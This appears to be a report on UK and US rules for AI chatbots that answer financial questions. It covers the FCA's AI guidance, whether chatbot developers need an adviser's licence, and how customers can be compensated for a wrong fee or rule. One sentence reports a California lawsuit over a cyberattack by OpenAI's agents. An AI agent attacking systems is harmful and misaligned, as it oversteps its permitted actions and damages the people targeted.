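Most of these concern the future structure of the market more than wrong answers today, but two could affect factual errors directly. If the FCA used AI in supervision, it could compare the fees quoted in a firm's transcripts with the fees its customers paid, which would take human examiners far too long. The public-interest service would itself need to give accurate answers. If it misstated a pension allowance, it might do more harm than a commercial chatbot, because people would have more reason to trust an official assistant.

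HSF Kramer notes that the review considered shared dependence on AI the most important change to monitor, because supervising individual firms does not cover this risk. Suppose three banks use the same model and it gives all their customers an outdated rule about pension withdrawals. A customer who checks the first bank's answer with the second would take the matching answers as confirmation. Each bank's monitoring would show only its own errors, so none would see how widely the false rule had spread.

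The review also predicts that accountability inside firms will become harder as AI takes more decisions. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* says firms will have to specify who is accountable for which decisions and what that means day to day. Tamara Raoufi, quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, says "who is responsible?" becomes a harder question when systems act on people's behalf. The existing rules already make responsibility fairly clear for an assistant that only answers questions about fees.

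### The October 2026 paper

The FCA published its promised examples on October 19, 2026. It had reopened its online "AI Input Zone" in May to ask what good practice looked like, Ropes & Gray reports. In June it said the examples would cover AI governance, model testing, fairness to customers and explainability, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026).

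The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples of good practice and areas for improvement from discussions with the industry, supervisory work and the FCA's AI Lab, which includes the AI Live Testing scheme. This evidence is useful for showing what firms do and where they go wrong, but less suitable for estimating how common each problem is. Firms that volunteer for an FCA testing scheme are probably more careful than average, while supervisors may spend more time on firms with problems.

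LawFuel lists the paper's three areas of focus as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (Prickett, 2026) also emphasises consumer outcomes and resilience.

#### Customer outcomes

The examples on customer outcomes deal with testing results across groups of customers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). For a fee assistant, this would mean checking whether older customers, or customers who mention a recent bereavement in the same message, get the right figure as often as others. A test that used only short, clearly written questions could miss such differences.

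In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone also says that each use of AI carries different risks and needs its own controls. Bradley says the FCA paper highlights controls where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. An insurer might apply light checks to a model that summarises internal meetings, but test it much more thoroughly before letting it tell a customer whether a policy covers flood damage.

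#### Oversight and monitoring

The examples also cover who is responsible for an AI system. A media alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) describes the paper's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and monitoring gaps, and says governance is lagging behind deployment. This is the alert's summary, published with industry comments, so the FCA may have been more measured.

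These weaknesses tend to reinforce one another. If nobody is responsible for the fee assistant, nobody asks for a monthly report on its errors, and without that report managers have no reason to intervene. A firm can have an AI committee, a policy and a list of approved tools, but no employee whose job includes checking the assistant's answers against the actual fees. Ropes & Gray advise firms to be able to show evidence of how their AI governance works in practice.

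EconoTimes reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech on the day the paper appeared. Rusu said that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. If an AI assistant misquoted a fee to 20,000 customers, that might be a significant failure. If staff caught the same error an hour before launch, it might be a near miss, and a report could help other firms that use the same model. Firms would need to know how large an error they must report, or the FCA could receive thousands of trivial reports or almost none.

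#### Reliance on suppliers

The FCA maintains that firms remain responsible for AI services supplied by third parties. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the risk that firms depend too heavily on those providers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, meaning those that matter most.

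Overreliance can cause factual errors as well as outages. If the platform's model supplier has an outage, the platform might switch to an older backup model that nobody has tested on questions about fees. The service would stay up and customers would not notice the switch, but the answers could be much less accurate. A good resilience plan therefore includes testing the backup, or replacing the assistant with a link to the fund's documents until the main model returns.

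The communications rule applies both to a bank with millions of customers and to a small advice firm that pays £40 a month for the same model. The bank can negotiate for advance notice of model changes and access to test results, but the small firm probably can't. The small firm can still limit which questions the model answers.

#### Legal status

EconoTimes reports that the examples introduce no new requirements. Like FINRA's annual oversight report, the paper isn't binding, so the FCA would have to prove a breach of a rule such as the Consumer Duty.

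The paper could still affect a case, because the Duty depends partly on what a prudent firm should have foreseen. If the FCA has publicly described a weakness and a firm has the same weakness a year later, the firm will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Following the good examples would help a firm show that it had acted reasonably, but a misstated fee would still be an error.

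### Principles or detailed rules?

Critics say the October paper doesn't tell firms enough. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the paper "shines little light on regulatory expectations" (Rundle, 2026). The paper was published before the Treasury Committee's deadline and covers both subjects the committee raised. But the committee had asked for comprehensive guidance, and a set of examples that creates no new requirements is a modest response.

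Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has defended the regulator's approach by arguing that AI changes every few months, too quickly for detailed rules. A rule written in 2023 might have required firms to approve each chatbot script in advance, which would have suited the keyword systems of the time but not a language model that writes a new answer for every customer. The duty not to mislead applies to both. Principles also make it harder for a firm to follow the letter of a rule while its customers keep getting wrong answers.

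The argument from speed is weaker when applied to the rules on senior managers. A model may change every few months, but how much evidence a manager should see before approving it changes much more slowly. The FCA could describe what a reasonable manager would have asked for in a few realistic cases without specifying any technology. Rundle's criticism therefore seems strongest on accountability. It is weaker on the communications rule, because a firm needs little guidance to know that it shouldn't tell customers the wrong fee.

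Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn of stricter supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 financial companies. Those failings concern the use of AI generally, so the figure is not a count of firms whose tools gave false answers. LawFuel also predicts more supervisory scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the paper's good and poor practices. In November, the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

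More scrutiny will not necessarily lead to many fines. Rathi has said that the FCA will not pursue firms every time something goes wrong with AI, but will intervene over egregious failures that firms don't deal with. The FCA can also require a firm to pay for an independent expert to review its systems, or agree limits on the firm's activities until it fixes a problem. A platform could therefore spend several hundred thousand pounds correcting its fee assistant without the public learning the details.

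If the FCA follows Rathi's approach, its first public case about a false AI answer will probably involve a firm that ignored months of complaints. Such a case would be relatively easy to win under existing rules, but it would do little to help a firm that has tested its assistant, found one wrong fee in 500 and wants to know whether it can launch.

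## Chatbots that give financial answers without a licence

People can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about a fund's fee instead of asking a bank or broker. If the answer is wrong, most of the rules that bind banks, brokers and advisers don't apply, because the chatbot's developer is not acting as a licensed financial firm. Lawmakers in the US and the UK drew the regulatory perimeter, which determines whether the developer needs a licence, mainly with human advisers and newsletters in mind.

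### What the chatbots offer

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting US subscribers to its Pro plan link their financial accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. Plaid's technology chief wrote that the resulting answers go "beyond generic guidance" and that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about personal finance (Robinson, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*).

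Users can connect ChatGPT to accounts at institutions including Schwab, Fidelity, Chase and Robinhood, according to the Miami Herald. It can read the accounts and, according to Driscoll (2026), analyse investment risk, but it can't trade, pay bills or move money. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5 out of 100 on complex personal finance tasks in OpenAI's own benchmark. OpenAI said that users may eventually be able to apply for credit cards in ChatGPT.

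OpenAI states on its help page that users are responsible for their own financial decisions. The page also lists things ChatGPT cannot do, such as making trades, filing taxes and acting as "your financial, legal, tax, or investment adviser". The first two are limits on the software, but whether ChatGPT acts as an investment adviser is a legal question that OpenAI can't settle on a help page.

Other developers have used similar terms. Google has told users not to rely on Gemini's answers as financial advice. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms went further and barred users from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities, because Anthropic was not a registered investment adviser. Many users have probably never read these terms.

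### Who counts as an investment adviser in the US

The Investment Advisers Act defines an adviser as a person who is in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or about buying and selling them. Suppose ChatGPT has access to data showing that a user earns $60,000 a year and holds $100,000 of their employer's shares. The user asks what to do, and ChatGPT replies, "Sell half and buy this index fund, which charges 0.05% a year." The fund actually charges 0.50%.

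The reply is clearly advice about securities. Much of what people ask chatbots about money, such as how to pay off a credit card, does not concern securities and so falls outside the Act.

It is less certain whether OpenAI is in the business of giving advice. Advice doesn't have to be a company's main activity, and SEC staff consider whether the company presents itself as an adviser, charges for advice or regularly recommends specific securities. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not an adviser, which helps its case. But if only 1% of the 200 million people who ask it about personal finance each month received a recommendation about a specific security, that would be two million people a month.

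Compensation includes almost any economic benefit, and SEC staff don't require a separate fee for the advice. A Pro subscription that includes the finance feature probably qualifies. The free version is a harder case, although advertising revenue or a commission from a card issuer could count.

### Lowe v. SEC and personal advice

The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC asked a court to stop him.

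The Supreme Court held that the exclusion protected the newsletters because they contained genuine commentary rather than promotion, Lowe offered them to the public on a regular schedule, and, most importantly, their advice was impersonal. The Court contrasted them with the person-to-person relationships the Act was meant to regulate. Three justices thought the Act covered Lowe but that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevented the SEC from banning the newsletters.

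A chatbot's explanation of what an expense ratio is can reasonably be called impersonal if everyone gets much the same wording, but advice to sell half of one's shares in an employer cannot, because it depends on what the user owns. A chatbot also has no regular circulation, since it answers whenever someone asks.

In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal judge refused to dismiss a case against a stock picker known as Tokyo Joe, who ran a subscription website and allegedly also emailed subscribers individual advice. The ruling showed that publishing online did not guarantee protection under *Lowe*.

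OpenAI could argue that it sells a general tool, like a spreadsheet, and that users advise themselves with it, but a spreadsheet doesn't name a fund to buy. *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a commodities law case, involved software that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not excuse the seller from registering. But that seller had told customers to follow every signal without question, whereas OpenAI tells users to consult a professional.

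A chatbot that reads a paying user's holdings and recommends particular trades seems to meet the Act's definition of an adviser, though no court or SEC order appears to have decided the point. If OpenAI is an adviser under the Act, it must act in its clients' best interest, a duty The Next Web cites as a difference between human advisers and ChatGPT. The Act's anti-fraud provisions also cover unregistered advisers, so the SEC could pursue a falsely stated 0.05% fee by proving negligence.

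Some companies have chosen to register. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in a post reproduced by Backlist that "we registered the AI agent itself with the SEC". The legal registrant is presumably a company, since the Act applies to people and organisations.

### Information, guidance and advice in the UK

In the UK, it is a crime to carry on a regulated activity as a business without authorisation or an exemption. Advising on investments is a regulated activity, but giving neutral facts or general guidance usually is not. Since 2018, investment advice from most authorised firms has been regulated only if it is a personal recommendation, meaning that the firm presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances. An older and wider test applies to unauthorised companies and covers advice on the merits of buying or selling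 a particular investment.

| Answer | Category | From most authorised firms | From an unauthorised developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This fund charges 0.50% a year." | Information | Not regulated advice | Not regulated advice |
| "Compare fees and risks before choosing a fund." | Guidance | Not regulated advice | Not regulated advice |
| "This fund is cheap and worth buying." | View on a particular investment | Usually not regulated advice | Probably regulated advice |
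| "You won't need your £20,000 for ten years, so put it in this fund." | Personal recommendation | Regulated advice | Probably regulated advice |

The wider test excludes newspapers and regularly updated news services whose main purpose is not to give investment advice. A chatbot that writes individual replies doesn't look much like either, though a developer could argue that it does.

A chatbot that only misstates a fee has given false information, not advice, even if a customer loses money by relying on it. A licence requirement for advice would therefore not cover many of the factual errors chatbots make, unless they came with a recommendation.

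EconoTimes reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its regulatory perimeter, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes this. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice to test the FCA's conclusion, but accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".

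Fatchett has a point, because the statutory test for advice focuses on what someone tells an investor, and a general chatbot could make the same recommendation as a specialist one. The FCA's distinction is easier to defend for a chatbot that occasionally names a fund than for one with a finance dashboard and access to the user's accounts.

Since April 2026, authorised firms with the right permission have been able to offer "targeted support", which means suggesting products to groups of customers in similar circumstances without giving each customer full advice. An unlicensed developer can't use this regime, even if its chatbot makes much the same suggestion.

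### The FCA's statement on AI agents

On November 24, 2026, the FCA warned developers that a business cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Activities that may need permission include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice.

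The FCA is most concerned about AI agents that do more than provide information, for example by moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) notes that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will need it later as they develop. A developer might launch a chatbot that only explains mortgages, then add a button that sends the user's details to a lender. The button could make the developer a credit broker even if the chatbot's answers hadn't changed.

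OpenAI would need authorisation or an authorised partner to let people in the UK link their payment accounts to ChatGPT, even if the chatbot gave no advice. Collecting information from those accounts is itself a regulated service there.

The FCA acknowledged that the legal questions become harder when a model uses personal context. A user might mention a £20,000 inheritance in March and ask about investment funds in June. If the chatbot has stored the first message, a general answer could become a personal recommendation without the developer planning it.

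The FCA also wants developers to warn users about how far they can rely on a model's answers about money, Albu reports. These disclaimers should be clear, consistent, proportionate to the risk and backed by operational safeguards. They could correct one common misunderstanding. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, EconoTimes reports. But a disclaimer doesn't correct a wrong fee, so a more useful safeguard would be for the chatbot to look up the fund's current fee, or decline to quote one if it can't.

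EconoTimes also reports that the FCA set no deadline when it asked for the disclaimers in October. The FCA can act against a developer that carries on a regulated activity without permission, but it has much less power over one that ignores the request and whose activities are not regulated.

The FCA has published separate guidance for consumers on delegating to agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes two of the suggestions: approve each transaction, or let the agent act within preset limits. Approving each transaction protects a user from a wrong fee only if the approval screen takes the figure from the fund rather than from the agent.

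### Laws that apply without a licence

Developers not covered by financial licensing rules still have to obey general consumer protection law, which in the US includes the FTC's ban on deception and similar state statutes. The FTC has already applied its ban to AI that offers a professional service. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which paid $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

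A developer that advertised "accurate answers about your money" without adequate evidence could face a similar case. An isolated wrong answer is less clearly a deceptive practice when the developer has warned users about mistakes.

The federal ban on unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP) may also apply to some chatbots. The Consumer Financial Protection Act covers companies that advise consumers on individual financial matters, and its exception for publications does not extend to tailored recommendations. The Act seems to cover a chatbot that uses a person's card balances to recommend which debt to pay first. State attorneys general could enforce the ban if the CFPB did not.

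States have begun suing OpenAI, but not over financial matters. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and describe harms involving delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence. California sued in November over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, according to the Los Angeles Times.

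A state could still model a case about financial answers on the October complaints. It would need to show that a developer had presented its chatbot as reliable on financial questions while knowing, perhaps from its own tests, that the chatbot often got fees or tax rules wrong. But a jury may judge a $450 overcharge very differently from a death.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading commercial practices, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The Act clearly covers false claims about a chatbot, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot's mistake about another company's fund. The FCA has no direct powers under the Act, and the Mills Review recommended that it seek them.

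### Should the perimeter move?

The main argument for extending the regulatory perimeter is that people need the same protection wherever they ask a question. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, often without realising that the usual protections don't apply. In an April survey, the FCA asked 5,026 consumers about a person who had taken investment advice from such a tool. Only 40% knew there was no formal route for recourse, according to EconoTimes.

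Licensed firms also complain of unfair competition. TLT points out that an AI platform can narrow a consumer's options or recommend a course of action without the duties that a regulated firm would have. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, calls for a level playing field. Advisers have an interest in burdening a free competitor, but the unequal treatment is real. A bank is accountable to the FCA if its assistant misquotes a savings rate, while the developer of a chatbot that makes the same mistake usually is not.

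The main argument against extending licensing to chatbots is that people could lose free help and get nothing in its place. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, A&O Shearman reports. Someone with £2,000 in an account paying 1% would gain £60 a year by moving it to one paying 4%, but no adviser could make a living from giving that advice. If developers needed a licence to offer it, some would probably program their chatbots to refuse. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, also quoted by International Adviser, doubts that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" will close the advice gap unless it understands the client.

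The size of a chatbot's mistakes matters as much as their number. If its simple answers about savings rates helped 1,000 people gain £60 each, they would be £60,000 better off in total. If it also misled 20 of them about a pension rule and each lost £5,000, the group would be £40,000 worse off overall. Licensing would help if it prevented the pension mistakes without stopping the answers about savings rates.

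The existing rules for automated advice may also be unsuitable. In an article written soon after GPT-4's release, the Cato Institute called robo-adviser regulation "a poor fit" for language models, arguing that a traditional robo-adviser can be traced to a provider that presents itself as a robo-adviser. That argument is weaker now that an AI developer offers a finance dashboard under its own name.

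The FCA has options between full licensing and no rules. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) explains that the review asked the FCA to examine general-purpose models within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the regulatory perimeter, or leave the perimeter as it is. Deloitte notes that the examination should cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt.

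Deloitte also describes the Designated Activities Regime, which can bring a particular activity under FCA rules even when the provider is not otherwise regulated. Under such rules, a developer might have to test its chatbot's answers about pension tax and correct known errors, without having to become a fully licensed adviser. Full authorisation makes more sense for chatbots that read a user's accounts and recommend particular investments, because they do much of what a human adviser does. The cost of a licence would be hard to justify for a chatbot that only explains what an annuity is.

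## Who compensates a customer who relied on a wrong answer

A customer who puts $100,000 into a fund because an AI assistant quoted a fee of 0.05% instead of 0.50% pays about $450 more a year than expected. Regulators sometimes make a firm repay its customers, as FINRA did with Robinhood, but they act in few cases, and a fine alone doesn't refund anyone. The customer will usually have to ask for the money back, starting with the firm that offered the assistant.

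### Negligent misrepresentation

In common-law countries, the natural claim is negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that cause financial loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot, the Civil Resolution Tribunal set out five things the claimant must prove.

| Element | In the fund-fee example |
|---|---|
| The firm owed the customer a duty of care | Likely for a firm's own customer, less clear for a stranger using a public website |
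| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | Easy, because the prospectus gives 0.50% |
| The firm made it negligently | Depends on how the firm built and checked the assistant |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Likely if the customer bought soon after the chat, unless they had seen the correct fee |
| The reliance caused a loss | Only if the customer would otherwise have done something cheaper |

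The last element can eliminate most of a customer's claim. A customer who would otherwise have bought a similar fund charging 0.05%, and who discovers the error after two years, has lost about $900. If every comparable fund charged 0.50%, the customer may have lost nothing.

Customers can't normally recover losses caused by a fall in the market. In *South Australia Asset Management v York Montague* (1996), a case about negligent property valuations, the House of Lords limited damages to the losses that follow from the information being wrong. If an AI tool wrongly gives a fund's fee as 0.05% and the fund then drops 20%, it would have dropped by about as much had the fee been correct.

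American states differ on the duty of care. New York, for example, requires a special relationship between the parties, which a client can show more easily against an investment adviser than against a bank.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund within a week. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

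Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument was also weak because companies are generally liable for what their authorized human agents tell customers.

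The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Courts don't have to follow *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, even in British Columbia, where the tribunal that decided it handles small claims. Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and "rather superficially analyzed" in a message to other private-law scholars. The airline defended itself badly. It relied on contract terms it didn't produce, and it gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal therefore never had to decide how much testing a careful company does. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Moffatt consulted it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

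The reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* could still persuade a court hearing a claim against a bank. Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental development of the law on automated tools, and a company's responsibility for its own website is not specific to airlines. A bank that showed two years of good test results would have a much better defence than Air Canada had, but its defence would be that it took reasonable care, not that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

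English law probably gives the same result. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. The group concluded that businesses can't avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Freshfields explains that liability is more likely when a company presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. A broker does this when it puts an assistant on its website under its own name. The statement isn't binding, though English judges have adopted earlier ones.

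### What care a court might expect

Judge Learned Hand suggested a way to think about negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it would probably prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss without it, and L the size of the loss. If a precaution prevents only part of the risk, only that part is weighed against B.

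Suppose a broker's AI assistant answers 50,000 questions about fees each year and gets one in 500 wrong, or 100 a year. If a fifth of the customers who receive a wrong answer buy a fund because of it, and each loses $900 before noticing the error, the expected loss is $18,000 a year.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly loss prevented | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take fees directly from a database, which removes 90% of errors | $10,000 | $16,200 | Yes |
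| Also have staff check every answer, at $2 each | $100,000 | At most $1,800 | No |

A small adviser whose assistant answers 500 such questions a year has an expected loss of only $180, so under the formula it wouldn't have to spend $10,000 on a database. But the adviser could stop the assistant from quoting fees and have it link to the prospectus instead, which costs almost nothing. A court could find the adviser negligent for not doing that.

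Larger losses can reverse these answers. One chatbot in Saturn's test made a pension mistake that could have cost a saver £17,500. If the broker's assistant answered questions like that, and the 20 misled customers lost $20,000 each, the expected loss would be $400,000 a year. It would then be worth spending $100,000 to have staff check every answer, even if they caught only a third of the mistakes.

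Courts rarely do this calculation, and American juries usually hear only that the defendant had to take reasonable care. The formula also needs an error rate, so a broker that never measured one can't use the formula to defend itself, and the customer's lawyer will probably argue that failing to measure it was careless. The formula doesn't replace other duties, such as an adviser's duty to act in its client's best interest.

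### Routes to compensation in the United States

A customer's claim against a broker normally goes to arbitration run by FINRA. FINRA's rules let customers demand arbitration even if their contract doesn't mention it, and most brokerage contracts require it. Customers generally have six years from the event that led to the claim to file. The arbitrators can award damages for negligence and can consider a breach of FINRA's rules, although those rules don't give customers a right to sue.

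Arbitration is usually quicker than a lawsuit, but it does little to develop the law. Arbitrators normally explain an award only if both sides ask them to, and courts can overturn it only on narrow grounds. Arbitrators may already have ordered a firm to compensate someone for a chatbot's mistake in an award that doesn't mention the chatbot.

Clients of investment advisers have a weaker federal remedy. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can ask a court to void an unlawful advisory contract and order their fees returned, but can't sue for damages under section 206. A client who paid the adviser $1,000 might recover some or all of it, but not the extra $450 that went to the fund. The client needs a state-law claim, such as negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, to recover the $450. Many advisory contracts require arbitration of those claims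 too.

Consumers cannot sue under the federal UDAAP ban, so the bank customer who paid $144 in unexpected account fees would have to sue for negligent misrepresentation or under a state consumer protection statute. Some of those statutes allow double or triple damages, which makes a small claim more worthwhile.

The practical obstacle in all these cases is the small size of the loss, since few lawyers would take on a $450 claim. Customers who were told the same wrong fee could share the cost of a lawsuit, but the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 blocks most state-law class actions for more than 50 people over misstatements connected with buying mutual funds or listed shares. A federal class action under Rule 10b-5 would require proof of scienter, and ordinary carelessness does not meet that standard. Customers are therefore least likely to be compensated for a careless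 error that costs many people a little, unless a regulator steps in.

### Routes to compensation in the United Kingdom

UK customers with small losses have an easier option in the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves complaints against financial firms at no charge to the customer. It decides each complaint based on what the ombudsman considers fair and reasonable, and its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

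The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2024 decision *DRN-4975443* involved a mistake much like the wrong fund fee, but made by a person. A Cynergy Bank customer had £59,193.19 in a one-year savings account paying 3.50%, and phoned about moving to one that paid 5.07%. The bank's agent told him he had earned £2,083.11 in interest so far, but the correct figure was £1,606.32. He switched early, paid a penalty of £1,021.69 and received £476.79 less than he expected.

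The Ombudsman's investigator rejected the complaint because the correct figure was available in the bank's online service, which the customer had used at about that time. The ombudsman disagreed, finding that the customer had reasonably relied on the agent and would probably have left his savings where they were if he had known the correct figure. Cynergy had to restore his savings to where they would have been and pay him £300. The result would probably be the same if a chatbot had given the wrong answer.

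Customers receive much less compensation for a false statement that didn't mislead them. In *DRN-5671811* (2025), Barclays read a customer an inaccurate script that, he said, it had used for ten years. He spotted the error immediately and received nothing. The ombudsman also refused to consider other customers who might have heard the script, because regulating banks is the FCA's job. If 5,000 people are given a wrong fee and three complain, the Ombudsman can help only those three.

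The Ombudsman has also dealt with a complaint involving a bank chatbot, though it was about confusion and delay rather than a false fact. Ulster Bank had offered a couple £300 in total after problems opening a joint account, and the ombudsman in *DRN-5297356* (2025) thought that was enough. In February, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. It added that "advice" from an unregulated AI platform falls outside its remit, so someone who is told the wrong fee by ChatGPT can't take a complaint there.

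The government plans to change the Ombudsman's test. HM Treasury's *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution* describes legislation that would link what is fair and reasonable to whether the firm met its obligations under FCA rules. A bill was going through Parliament in August, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FOS confirms next phase of redress system reforms*. The change should make little difference to a customer who was told the wrong fee, since a false fee probably breaches the communications rule even if the firm was careful. It could matter more to a customer who misunderstood true statements.

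Customers can also go to court under section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which lets private individuals sue over losses caused by breaches of many FCA rules, including the communications rule for investment firms, unless the firm took reasonable steps to comply. The FCA chose not to extend this right to breaches of the Consumer Duty. The ombudsman can still consider the Duty, so a customer complaining about an accurate but unhelpful chatbot has a better chance with the ombudsman than in court.

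### Disclaimers and the duty to check

Almost every AI assistant carries a warning that it can make mistakes. A disclaimer defeated a similar claim in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create liability for financial loss, but the bank had given its credit reference "without responsibility". Parliament has since restricted such disclaimers, and an unfair one no longer binds a consumer. The FCA also bans investment firms from excluding their regulatory duties to clients.

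The wording and position of a warning matter. "This assistant cannot look up current fees" warns a customer not to rely on any fee it quotes. "AI can make mistakes", in small grey type below a precise answer such as 0.05%, doesn't help the customer decide which answers to doubt. *Chatbots duty of care*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, argues that contract terms and fixed warnings alone shouldn't define a chatbot provider's duty. If a company markets its chatbot as an "intelligent assistant", users may be entitled to expect something close to a human assistant's service.

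Firms often argue that the customer should have checked the answer. That argument failed in *Moffatt* and the Cynergy case, even though the correct information was on the company's own website. The argument is stronger if the customer saw the 0.50% fee on a confirmation screen and bought the fund anyway. English courts can reduce damages when claimants contributed to their own loss, but Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that a reduction is less likely for someone using AI privately than for a business.

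#### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known US ruling on a disclaimer for AI answers favoured the developer, but it came in a defamation case. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT's summary included the false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group, according to the ABA Journal. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia trial judge ruled for the company in May 2025.

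*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the decision against Walters: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had not shown any recoverable damages. The order, quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025), relies on the fact that the journalist had been warned repeatedly and knew that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses". The journalist did not believe the claim about Walters.

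A customer who buys a fund because an AI tool misstated its fee is in a very different position from Walters. Defamation harms the person a statement describes, and Walters lost partly because the reader didn't believe the statement. In a misrepresentation case, the reader loses money because they believed the answer. The judge also didn't consider a bank or broker that offers the assistant as its own and has the right answer in its records. Courts in other states don't have to follow a Georgia trial judge's ruling.

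The negligence ruling is more relevant. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce errors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). A customer suing a broker should therefore bring evidence of what careful brokers do, such as connecting their assistants to a fee database. Goldman notes that the judge also rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for everything its model hallucinates.

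#### Rulings against Google

In 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against Google over false claims about two publishing companies in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). The judges treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). ASIS International reports that the court also found that telling users to verify the information didn't protect Google, and that the company will appeal.

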